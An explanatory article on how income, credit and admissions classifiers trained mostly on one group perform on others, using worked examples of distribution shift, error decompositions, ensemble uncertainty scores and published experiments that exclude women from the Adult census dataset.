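# Credit, admissions and census-income classifiers trained mostly on one group: accuracy on the others, and what uncertainty scores reveal

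## What it means to train on one group and predict for another

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not, or law students who will pass the bar exam and those who will fail. It learns from past records in which the outcome is known. Those records often describe one group of people far better than another. A lender knows how its own borrowers repaid but knows much less about the people it turned away. A law school with few Black graduates has few records from which a model can learn how Black students perform on the bar exam. People then use the model on everyone. Researchers call any difference between the population a model was trained on and the population it is used on distribution shift. How accurate the model is for underrepresented people depends on several factors that are easy to confuse, and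 the following example separates them.

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) constructed such an example in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*. They used the Adult dataset, about 49,000 US census records that are a standard test bed in fairness research. They removed all women from the training data, then trained classifiers to predict from details such as schooling and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on both women and men. The advantage of this artificial set-up is that the women's true incomes are on record, so anyone can check where the male-trained model was wrong. A real lender can seldom do this for the people it refused.

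### From features to a decision

The features, X, are the facts on file about a person. The outcome, Y, is what the model predicts, and it equals 1 if the person earns more than $50,000 and 0 otherwise. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, describe the usual method, supervised learning, as learning the function that links features to outcome from data that contain both, in order to apply it to new people whose outcome is unknown. Because a model can fit the accidents of its training data, analysts hold back some records and measure error only on those. But the held-back records can't measure error for a group missing from the data. If the data include only men, so do the held-back records, and the measured error is a sound estimate only for men.

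Most classifiers first compute a score, R = f(X), usually a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimated probability. Someone then picks a threshold, and everyone whose score reaches it gets the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) treat as ideal a model whose score equals the share of people with the same features who have the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5, this model always predicts the more likely outcome, but it is still wrong about many people. If 75% of men with certain features earn above the income cutoff, the model predicts a high income for every man with those features and is wrong about 25% of them.

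To see who bears the errors, analysts compute them separately for each group g. With G for the group a person belongs to, the usual measures are these, the two rates being defined as in Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*:

- Subgroup accuracy = P(Ŷ = Y | G = g), the share of correct predictions within the group. The group's error is one minus this.
- False negative rate = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g), the share of the group's actual high earners whom the model labels low earners.
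- False positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of its actual low earners whom the model labels high earners.

A group's error rate depends on its false negative rate, its false positive rate and its base rate b, the share of the group that has the outcome: error = b × (false negative rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate). A model can therefore have high accuracy and still make many errors of one kind. If 10% of a group are high earners and the model labels everyone a low earner, it is 90% accurate but misses every high earner. Schenk and Kern point out that in some applications one kind of mistake matters far more than the other. When the outcome is repayment, a false negative harms a reliable borrower, who gets no loan, while a false positive is a loan that goes bad, which mostly harms the lender.

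All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC (also written AUROC) does not. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. Halving every score leaves AUC unchanged, so it does not measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Analysts choose what counts as a positive case. When Lahoti and colleagues test a warning score, the positive cases are the people whom the classifier got wrong, so an AUC of 0.8 there measures how well the warnings pick out mistakes, not how well the classifier predicts income.

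### How the missing group can differ

Suppose the only feature is whether a person has a university degree, and take 1,000 men. Of the 400 with a degree, 300 earn above the line. Of the 600 without one, 100 do. A classifier fitted to these men gives graduates a score of 0.75 and everyone else about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts high income for graduates and low income for everyone else. The table shows the results of applying this rule, unchanged, to three invented populations of 1,000 women.

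| Population | Degree: over / under $50,000 | No degree: over / under $50,000 | Error | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (training data) | 300 / 100 | 100 / 500 | 20% | 25% | 17% | 0.79 |
| Women, covariate shift | 525 / 175 | 50 / 250 | 22.5% | 9% | 41% | 0.75 |
| Women, concept shift | 100 / 300 | 100 / 500 | 40% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.56 |
| Women, lower base rate | 75 / 150 | 25 / 750 | 17.5% | 25% | 17% | 0.79 |

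Under covariate shift, the mix of features, P(X), differs between the groups, but the chance of the outcome given those features, P(Y | X), does not. Here 700 of the women have degrees, and a woman with a degree has the same 75% chance of a high income as a man with one. Error rises a little because more people are now in the category where the rule was always wrong a quarter of the time. The false positive rate more than doubles. No rule using this one feature would do better for these women, but an auditor who saw only the false positive rate would conclude that the model had failed on them. Pfohl and colleagues prove more generally that, under covariate shift, the best model for the whole population is also the best for each group, and adding group membership as a feature brings no expected benefit. This result applies to an ideal model. A real one fitted to a handful of male graduates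 may have estimated their rate badly, which then harms a group made up mostly of graduates.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). Pfohl and colleagues call it outcome shift when nothing else changes. The women in the third row have degrees as often as the men, but only 25% of the female graduates earn above the line, which could not have been learned from the men's records. Error doubles, and the ranking is little better than guessing. A rule fitted to these women would label all of them low earners and be wrong about 20% of them.

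*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is prevalent in tabular data, such as bank and census records, because these tables lack relevant variables and have hidden confounders. It affects image data less, since people label a picture of a horse the same way wherever the picture comes from. In the degree example, if female graduates work part-time more often than male graduates and the file has no column for hours, a degree will be associated with different odds of a high income for women than for men. If hours were the whole explanation, adding that column would turn the concept shift into a covariate shift.

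In the last row, three quarters of high earners and one sixth of low earners have degrees, among women as among men. Only the share of high earners differs, at 10% instead of 40%. The false negative rate, the false positive rate and the AUC stay the same because none of them depends on how many people have the outcome. Accuracy even improves. But the rule is still a poor one for these women. Of the 225 it labels high earners, only 75 are, and labelling every woman a low earner would cut the error from 17.5% to 10%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) lists credit risk among the fields where this pattern may arise. In credit, the pattern would mean that defaults become more or less frequent within a group, while the records of people who default and people who repay look much as they did before.

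These categories overlap, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) acknowledges that the terminology is sometimes confusing. The joint distribution of features and outcomes can be written as either P(Y | X) × P(X) or P(X | Y) × P(Y). Covariate shift changes P(X), concept shift changes P(Y | X), and a change of base rate changes P(Y). But by Bayes' rule, a change in P(Y) can also change P(Y | X). In both groups, a degree is 4.5 times as common among high earners as among low earners, so the odds that a graduate is a high earner are 4.5 times the group's base odds. For the men, that is 4.5 × 400/600, or three to one. For the women in the last row, it is 4.5 × 100/900, or one to two. The change of base rate alone has moved P(Y | X) for graduates from 75% to 33%, which someone using the first product will report as a concept shift. Telling the patterns apart requires the women's outcomes,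 which the training file lacks.

Sometimes the outcome rates of two groups can't be compared because a feature value appears in only one group. The census records, for example, include a person's relationship to others in the household, and one possible entry is "wife". If no man in the training file has that entry, there is no male rate to compare with the wives' rate. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails in this situation and proposes a replacement that remains well defined. The model still produces a score for every wife, but that score depends on how the algorithm extrapolates, and two algorithms with identical accuracy on men may extrapolate quite differently.

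### The gap between groups and the loss from exclusion

When a model trained on men errs more often on women, the difference in error is the between-group gap, which compares two groups under the same model. The loss from exclusion is a different quantity that compares two models on the same group. For women, it is the error on women of a model trained without them, minus the error on women of a model trained with them.

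The accuracy gap between groups can be large even when excluding one group from training doesn't reduce its accuracy, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the rule fitted to the 1,000 men, which has a 20% error rate, is applied to 1,000 women, and that 260 of the 400 female graduates and 210 of the 600 other women earn above the line. The rule predicts high income for graduates and low income for everyone else, so it misclassifies 140 + 210 = 350 women, an error rate 15 percentage points higher than the men's. A model fitted to the women would learn the same rule, because most female graduates earn above the line and most other women don't, so leaving women out of the training data did not make predictions for them less accurate.

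Suppose instead that only 160 women have degrees, that 10 of them are high earners, and that 50 of the 840 without degrees are too. The male rule misclassifies 150 + 50 = 200 women, or 20%, the same rate as for men. An audit comparing the two groups' error rates would therefore show no problem. But a model fitted to the women would label them all low earners and misclassify only 60, or 6%, so leaving women out of the training data raised their error rate by 14 percentage points.

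Whether training with B helps B depends on how the groups are combined. If those last 1,000 women are pooled with the 1,000 men in a file that has no column for sex, 310 of the 560 graduates are high earners, so the rule stays the same and the women gain nothing from being included. They gain only if the model can tell them from the men, or if there are enough of them to change the shared rule. This agrees with the finding of Pfohl and colleagues that a model with access to group membership should do better whenever P(Y | X) differs between groups. The loss from excluding a group also depends on the alternative model used for comparison, so a study that reports the loss without describing that model is incomplete.

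Why a gap can survive any amount of data is clearest from the decomposition by Chen and colleagues. They split each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance, so that the gap is

gap = | (noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁) |.

Variance is the part of the error that comes from having drawn one training sample and not another, and more records from the relevant group reduce it. Bias arises when the type of model is too rigid to fit a group well. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the available features would make. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected error gap of zero unless it receives additional information or predicts less well than it could. More records do not reduce noise, though more features may. The gap, whether persistent or zero, is therefore weak evidence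 of whether a group was under-represented. Auditors still report it because it takes only one model and one test set. To measure the loss from exclusion, they would have to train a second model on the missing records.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separate what a group gains from its own records from what it gains from everyone's. They model the error on group g as

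error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g counts the training records from the group, n counts all training records, and δ is a floor that no amount of data lowers. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model accounts for that correctly, σ is zero and men's records serve women as well as women's own. In a more typical case that they work through, two groups share the same slopes in a linear model but have different starting levels. Records from either group help to estimate the slopes. Only a group's own records help to estimate its own level, and that part of the error shrinks as 1/n_g. The formula fails at n_g = 0, where its first term is infinite, and Rolf and colleagues fit it only above a minimum number of records per group. It describes groups with thin representation. For a group with none, someone has to run the experiment.

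Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this on images and text. They held the amount of fine-tuning data constant, varied a group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and compared the results at 0% and 100%. Leaving out older patients made no difference for that group in a set of chest X-rays. For one source of images in a set of skin lesions, the model was almost 10% less accurate when it had trained on no images from that source. A group's rarity in the earlier training data did not reliably predict the effect. The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups was a better predictor. However, the researchers had trained each model on a random sample of the whole dataset before fine-tuning, so the group was absent only from the last stage. Even where they found no effect, the model could well do worse on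 a group that was absent from every stage.

One of the two measures can even improve while the other worsens. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a version of a face-detection dataset with annotations for perceived sex, removing women's faces from training narrowed the gap between the sexes but made the model worse at detecting women. This can happen only if women's detection rate was higher to begin with or men's fell further.

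### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the missing group's outcomes are unavailable, the next best thing would be a way to tell from the model's output that a person is unlike those in the training data. A score near 0.5 is not enough to show this, because it can arise in two ways. The training data may include thousands of people with the same features, half of whom earn above the income threshold. It may also include nobody similar, in which case the model's formula just happens to produce 0.5. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data of the same kind one collects. It corresponds to the noise in the decomposition by Chen and colleagues, and only new features reduce it. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. More records of similar people would reduce it.

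A common way to estimate the two is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models for the same task that differ by some element of chance. Lahoti and colleagues, for instance, use ten models built from decision trees, each with its own random seed and fitted on random subsamples of the training data. The models should produce similar probabilities where training records are dense, but their outputs tend to diverge where records are sparse, because there is little data to constrain them.

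Entropy turns this into numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. With M members that output p₁, …, p_M, and p̄ for their average:

- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average prediction;
- aleatoric part = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M, the average of the members' entropies;
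- epistemic part = total − aleatoric.

Information theorists call the epistemic part mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. If every plausible setting of the parameters leads to the same prediction, knowing the right one would not reduce that uncertainty, so the epistemic part is zero. The examples below show the calculation for ensembles of ten models.

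| Outputs of the ten models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five 0.1, five 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Five 0.4, five 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| All 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average and the same total of 1 bit. In the first, every member outputs 0.5 and has an entropy of 1 bit, so subtracting the average entropy from the total leaves zero disagreement. In the second, each member is fairly confident. H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both about 0.47, so the average entropy is 0.47 bits and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) uses a similar pair to show that total uncertainty alone is not enough. Collecting more records of the same kind would be a waste of money for the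 first person, but it may resolve the disagreement about the second. A single model always has an epistemic part of zero by this formula, however little data it had, because its average is just its own output.

The third ensemble shows a weakness in the entropy split. With a threshold of 0.5, half of its members would classify the person one way and half the other, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identified several such incoherencies and questioned whether total uncertainty splits into two additive parts at all. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the criticism that the epistemic measure stays low when members give different answers with low confidence, and it describes alternatives that compare members pair by pair. However,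 one of these can grow without limit when a single member assigns some outcome a probability near zero. The entropy split is still widely used, and it is best read as a rough index of disagreement.

The last ensemble is the worrying one for a group missing from the training data. Ten models fitted to the men in the degree example would all output about 0.75 for a female graduate, because the file contains enough male graduates, hundreds of them, for the models to agree. The epistemic part is therefore zero. If concept shift has put her real chance at 0.25, all ten predictions are too high. The aleatoric figure doesn't reveal the error either, because H(0.25) and H(0.75) are equal. Disagreement between models can pick out unusual features, but the data has no column for sex, so her features look like those of an ordinary man.

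## Census income: what happens to women's error when women are missing from the training data

Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted the Adult dataset from a 1994 US census database. According to *Adult* (1996), the dataset's page in the University of California, Irvine's public repository, he kept people older than 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had an income above $100. The dataset covers 48,842 people and records 14 features for each, including age, education, marital status, occupation, weekly hours, race and sex. In the original documentation, Kohavi and Becker report that 23.9% of these people earned more than $50,000. They split the file at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing. Rolf and colleagues counted 21,790 men in the training file, of whom 30.6% are high earners, and 10,771 women, of whom 10.9% are.

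Few women in the file count as high earners, partly because the income line was set at $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the file to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was the 76th percentile for the whole population but the 89th for women. A classifier that labels every woman a low earner is therefore correct for 89.1% of the women in the file. Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression, a standard linear method, was correct for 92.7% of women and 85% of people overall, so on women it made only a third fewer mistakes than labeling them all low earners.

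Ding and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes, so they could set the income threshold anywhere from $6,000 to $70,000. Accuracy and the differences between groups both changed substantially with the threshold. The results below are for the $50,000 threshold, and a study with a threshold near the median might have found different results.

### Fewer errors, more missed high earners

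In 2018, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on four fifths of the 32,561 training records and tested it on the rest. They withheld the sex column, but women still made up about a third of the records used for training. The results therefore measure the gap between men and women, not the effect of excluding women, and provide a baseline for the experiments that did exclude them.

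The forest's scores were good for both sexes. Chen and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome (1 or 0), of 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women. Lower is better, but a low Brier score is easier to get when the outcome is rare, as it is for women here, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Giving every man a score of 0.306 and every woman a score of 0.109, their base rates, would produce Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.10. The forest's Brier scores were roughly 40% lower than these for both men and women.

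With a threshold of 0.5, the results are less even. The first three rows of the table give the base rates and error rates that Chen and colleagues measured, and the other rows are calculated from those.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High earners per 1,000 people | 306 | 109 |
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| High earners missed, per 1,000 people | 119 | 49 |
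| Low earners labelled high, per 1,000 people | 77 | 29 |
| Error | 19.6% | 7.8% |

(Chen and colleagues put the gap in error at 8.5 percentage points, give or take 6.9. The 11.8 points in the table fall inside that range.)

Women have the lower error mainly because the forest makes most of its mistakes on high earners, and few women are high earners. If 30.6% of women earned above the income threshold, and their error rates among high and low earners stayed the same, women's overall error would be 16.0%. The small share of high earners among women therefore accounts for about 70% of the gap.

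The same scarcity can raise the false negative rate. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.7 and 0.1, and both are correct, so that 70% of the people with the higher score and 10% of those with the lower one are high earners, whatever their sex. If 300 of 1,000 men score 0.7, the model finds 210 high earners and misses 70, for a false negative rate of 25% and an error of 16%. If only 50 of 1,000 women score 0.7, the model finds 35 high earners and misses 95. The false negative rate rises to 73%, while the error falls to 11%. The scores are equally reliable for both sexes, but most high-earning women share their features with many low earners.

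Pfohl and colleagues worked out how the best possible model behaves under several kinds of difference between groups, and found that it is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups under any of them. If the model knows each person's group, it is calibrated within every group, so a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance in each. Its false negative and false positive rates will still usually differ between groups. The exception, as in the degree example, is when the groups differ only in their base rates and the model ignores group membership.

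Pfohl and colleagues also propose a check in which the auditor reweights the whole population's test records until their features match the group's, then compares the model's error on the reweighted records with its error on the group. In the two-score example, reweighting the pooled records until 5% of them had the higher score would give an error of 11%, the same as the women's, so the mix of features explains the whole gap. When Pfohl and colleagues tried this on newer census records, features explained more of the differences between groups in predicting income than in predicting who has public health insurance. They divided people by race and ethnicity, not by sex, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true for women. They also acknowledge that, under covariate shift, a bad model that ignores group membership passes the check as easily as the best one.

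The gap in false negative rates is uncertain because the ranges for men and women overlap, with margins of error of 2.6 percentage points for men and 6.4 for women. The women's margin is so wide because a fifth of the training file contains only about 235 high-earning women. The gap in false positive rates is well outside the margins of error.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger difference among executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample. In this group, the forest missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of the high-earning women and 46.1% of the high-earning men. Knowing that someone is a manager evidently helps the forest find high earners, but it helps far more for men than for women. If the 41.2% figure comes from the same test records, it is based on perhaps 65 high-earning women managers, which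 would give a margin of error of about 12 points, half the difference between the sexes.

Chen and colleagues suggest the gap arises because the features explain more of the variation in managers' pay among men than among women. The data put all executive and managerial jobs in a single category, and finer categories might narrow the gap. If an employer used such a model to judge what candidates could earn elsewhere, it would underestimate the women whom the model wrongly classified as low earners.

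### What more records can repair

Finer job categories add features to the data. Adding records is different, and splitting error into noise, bias and variance helps to analyze its effect. Chen and colleagues define the three parts by imagining many training files of the same size, with one model fitted to each. For any one person, the optimal prediction is the outcome that is actually more likely given the person's features and group. The noise N is the chance that this prediction is wrong. The bias B is 1 if the models' majority prediction differs from the optimal prediction and 0 if it matches. The variance V is the share of models whose prediction differs from the majority prediction.

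For yes-or-no predictions the parts need weights before they add up. If c is the share of models that make the optimal prediction, the person's expected error is

error = (2c − 1) × N + B + V, when the majority is right, and

error = (2c − 1) × N + B − V, when the majority is wrong.

If a woman's features give her a 30% chance of a high income, the optimal prediction is "low" and the noise is 0.3. If 80% of the models predict "low", then c = 0.8, the bias is zero and the variance is 0.2, so her expected error is (2c − 1) × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.38. With more data of the same kind, the other models also predict "low", so the variance disappears and the error falls to 0.30, which is all noise.

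Suppose instead that the models were trained only on men, and that men with these features usually earn above the line. Now 80% of the models predict "high". The bias is 1, c is 0.2, and the expected error is −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62. Records of women could change the majority prediction, but adding more records of men will again make the remaining models agree with it. Because that prediction is wrong, the error rises to 0.70. Lower variance can therefore increase the error for a group missing from the training data.

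Chen and colleagues measured how the gap in error rates between men and women in the Adult data changes with more training records. They trained on samples of different sizes, all with the natural mix of men and women, and averaged the results over 50 trials. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. By extending the fitted curves to unlimited data, they estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain. The measured gap in false positive rates was already almost that small, so more data of the same kind would barely reduce it.

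Different noise levels may explain the remaining gap. Noise is hard to estimate, and Chen and colleagues tried three methods. The first, which compares each person with the most similar people in the data, gave estimates of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. All three methods gave men the higher upper limit, but they otherwise agree on little. The second puts men's noise at no more than 4%, which contradicts the first method's minimum of 10%. The third gives an upper limit of 13% for women, which is uninformative because labelling every woman a low earner is wrong only 10.9% of the time. It is credible that the data are noisier for men, but the levels are not well established.

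One of their preliminary tests bears more directly on exclusion. Fitting separate classifiers for men and women raised both groups' error rates, because each classifier had fewer records to learn from. Men's records were evidently of some use for predicting women's incomes, but this test leaves open how far they could replace women's own records.

### Replacing women's records with men's

Rolf and colleagues tested how women's error changes with their share of the training data in 2021. They fixed the training set at 10,771 records, the number of women available, and varied the women's share from 0 to 100% in 25 steps. They replaced each woman they removed with a man, so any change in error came from the mix of women and men, not the number of records. They left out the sex column and the categories "husband" and "wife". At each step they trained random forests of 400 trees on ten random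 draws, and they tested them all on the same held-out people, 5,421 of them women.

They then also varied the total number of training records and fitted their formula, error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ, to all the runs together. Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total.

| | σ² | p | τ² | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0 (to many decimals) |
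| Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The first and third columns of the published table are headed σ and τ, but the numbers only make sense as σ² and τ². If they were σ and τ, squaring them would give women an error of about 0.6%, whereas Ding and colleagues' regression misclassified about 7.3% of women in the same dataset.

With a training set made up entirely of women, the formula gives 0.078 × 10,771^(−0.018) + 0.43 × 10,771^(−0.59), which is 0.066 + 0.002, or an error of 6.8%. With 100 women and 10,671 men, the first term rises to 0.072 and the second stays the same, for a total of 7.4%. Replacing 99% of the women with men therefore raises women's error by about 0.6 percentage points, or some 30 extra mistakes among the 5,421 women in the test set. In the same calculation for men, their error rises from 17.4% to 19.0%.

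If the training set held those 100 women and only 100 men, the predicted error for women would be 9.1%. Adding another 10,571 men lowers it to 7.4%. Rolf and colleagues conclude that the total number of records affects a group's error more than the number from that group, as long as the group has at least 50.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact estimates. The women's exponent, 0.018, is so small that the first term is nearly constant, and halving it would take about 50 quadrillion times as many women. The fit therefore cannot reliably separate this term from the floor δ. The standard errors are correspondingly large, at 0.051 for a σ² of 0.078 and 0.052 for a floor of zero. So the zero in the last column does not mean that enough data would make women's incomes perfectly predictable. Rolf and colleagues also warn against taking the estimates literally. Still, the fitted curve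 describes a small loss over the range they tested, whichever term accounts for it.

Labelling every woman a low earner gives an error of 10.9%, and training on women's own records could lower that by at most about 4 points. The 0.6-point increase from leaving those records out is about a seventh of that. Its effect also depends on which mistakes make it up, because only 109 women in 1,000 are high earners. The extra mistakes would raise the false negative rate by more than 5 percentage points if they were all missed high earners, but would raise the false positive rate by less than one point if they were all low earners whom the forest labelled high.

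A forest trained mostly on men could wrongly predict high incomes for more women, or it could miss more of the women who do earn above the threshold. If women earn above the threshold less often than men with the same features, the forest will score women too high, and it may even miss fewer of the high earners. If it relies on signs of a high income that only men have, it will miss more of them. Rolf and colleagues report total error for this dataset, which doesn't separate the two kinds of error. A repeat of the experiment could separate them by reporting both rates.

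Including the columns for sex, husband and wife changes the predictions. Rolf and colleagues left these columns out of their main version but kept them in a second one. The predictions below come from the second version's fitted values and are shown alongside those of the main version.

| Columns for sex, husband and wife | Group | Error, all 10,771 records from the group | Error, 100 of the 10,771 |
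|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Women | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Left out | Men | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Kept in | Women | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| Kept in | Men | 17.7% | 20.4% |

When either group is rare in the training data, its error rises more if the forest is given a column identifying group membership. Rolf and colleagues think this happens because the forest has few records from which to learn anything specific to the rare group. A column that identifies women is useful if there are thousands of women to learn from, but with only a hundred, the forest may fit chance patterns.

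### No women at all

The formula does not cover a file without women, but Rolf and colleagues also trained forests on men alone. They report that at and near the extremes, accuracy again generally held up better without the three columns. A forest trained only on men has learned nothing about women, so the reason can no longer be that it learned something false about them.

A more likely cause is the "husband" category. If husbands earn more than other men, a forest trained on men can use that category to identify high earners, but no woman will have it. The "wife" category can't take its place, because nobody in the training data has it and so no tree has a reason to split on it. The forest therefore treats a married woman like a man who is not a husband. If both categories are removed, the forest has to rely on marital status, which means the same thing for men and women. Dropping the sex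 column does not fix the problem if "husband" stays in.

*Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) sets up the case of complete absence more directly. Its training data include outcomes only for men, and one of the comparison models learned from outcomes in the test population. The difference in performance between such a model and one trained on men is close to the loss from excluding women. But according to the paper, the attainable performance depends heavily on which people the random split puts in the training data, so one run with women and one without would not be enough to measure a loss of about a point.

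The same paper includes a case that looks milder but could be worse. The training data includes women, but only those who earn less than $50,000. A model that can identify women, from a sex column or from the word "wife", will probably learn to predict low earnings for every woman, because that prediction is correct for all the women in the training data. Checking only the total number of women in the file would miss the lack of high earners among them. Lahoti and colleagues left women out entirely when they tested whether uncertainty scores can flag the missing group.

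An obvious remedy is importance weighting, which counts women more heavily but can be used only if the training data include some. It is a simpler relative of the adversarial methods that adjust the weights during training. Rolf and colleagues weighted the sexes so that each counted for half. With 100 women among 10,771 records, every woman would count about 107 times as much as a man. On the Adult data, this weighting had little effect on performance. It gives the forest no new women to learn from, and there is little error to correct where men's records already predict women's incomes nearly as well as women's records do.

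### Why absence can cost so little

Groups are only sometimes interchangeable as training data. The distance between groups in the model's internal representation, which Alloula and colleagues found to be a good predictor in December 2025, helps explain when they are. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it makes a prediction. If two groups with the same outcome have similar lists, examples from one can stand in for examples from the other.

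A simple test trained a network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour is irrelevant to the answer, so a network can learn the task from red digits and apply it to green ones, but it can't learn to classify the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4 because it needs examples of their shapes. Accuracy hardly depended on the share of each colour in the training data, but it fell sharply for whichever range of digits became scarce. In the network's internal representation, the two ranges lay about twice as far apart as the two colours. Alloula and colleagues had made sure that the groups were equally common in the earlier training data, had the same share of odd digits and started from the same accuracy, so none of these could explain the difference.

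They also proved a theorem. It measures the distance between groups by total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Among people with the same outcome, let ε be the largest such distance between the two groups' representations. Fine-tune two classifiers on the same representation with different shares of each group. Then, for either group,

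| group accuracy₁ − group accuracy₂ | ≤ 2ε + | overall accuracy₁ − overall accuracy₂ |.

Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. If the groups' representations are within ε of each other, each group is also within ε of the whole population, so a classifier's accuracy on a group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Two classifiers' accuracies on the same group can therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies are one point apart, changing the mix of the training data can change a group's accuracy by at most five points.

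The guarantee covers only groups that lie close together, so those farther apart may or may not lose accuracy. In experiments on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments, Alloula and colleagues found that sensitivity did rise with distance. The effect of sex depended heavily on the task. When they fine-tuned whole networks, going from training data with none of a sex to data with only that sex raised balanced accuracy for that sex by about 0.4 percentage points in the chest X-rays and by about 6 in the skin photographs.

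Because most of these networks had already been trained on data from every group before fine-tuning, Alloula and colleagues also trained some from scratch. The relation between distance and sensitivity held, and the effects were about ten times as steep as when they retrained only the last layer. They also added a penalty that pushed the groups' representations together in the chest X-rays. Measured distance fell by 13%, and the sensitivity to the training mix disappeared. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is not a suitable remedy, but the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation of a causal link between distance and sensitivity.

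In the online comments, two of the rival explanations that Alloula and colleagues reject fit the results very well. The model's initial accuracy on a group and the imbalance in the group's outcomes each correlated with sensitivity at about 0.9 or more in absolute value. These explanations fail only in that they don't work in every dataset. The distances in the experiments are also not quite those in the theorem. Alloula and colleagues computed a distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged them, which can miss differences that appear only when several numbers are considered together. In small samples, the estimates run too high instead. For the skin photographs, even two random groups came out more than 0.25 apart.

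The theorem can't explain the Adult result. None of the experiments used tabular data, and a random forest has no layer of numbers in which to measure a distance. The theorem holds for any fixed representation, so it could be applied to the census features themselves. But if those features include "husband" and "wife", high-earning men and high-earning women differ so much that ε would be very large and the bound would allow almost any result. Without those categories, differences in occupation and hours might still make the bound useless. The theorem also concerns balanced accuracy, in which high earners count for half, whereas Rolf and colleagues measured plain error, in which high-earning women count for very little.

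The hypothesis fits the Adult data fairly well. Education, occupation and hours plausibly separate high from low earners in much the same way for both sexes, so a forest can learn most of what it needs from either. Rolf and colleagues also unintentionally ran something like the X-ray intervention. When they removed the three columns that most clearly distinguish women from men, the predicted rise in women's error from making women rare fell from 0.9 percentage points to 0.6, and the equivalent rise for men fell from 2.7 to 1.6. The fits are too imprecise to confirm the hypothesis. A proper test would train a neural network on the census table, measure how far apart it places men and women with the same income, and compare that distance with women's error when the training data contains no women.

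## Census income: models trained in one state or year and used in another

Leaving women out of the training data reduced accuracy for women only slightly in the Adult data, but those data cover a single year and use a $50,000 income threshold that few women or Black people reached. Ding and colleagues found that this threshold was the 88th percentile of Black incomes in 1994. Their logistic regression was correct for 91.4% of the Black people in the data, a higher rate than for people overall, although models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

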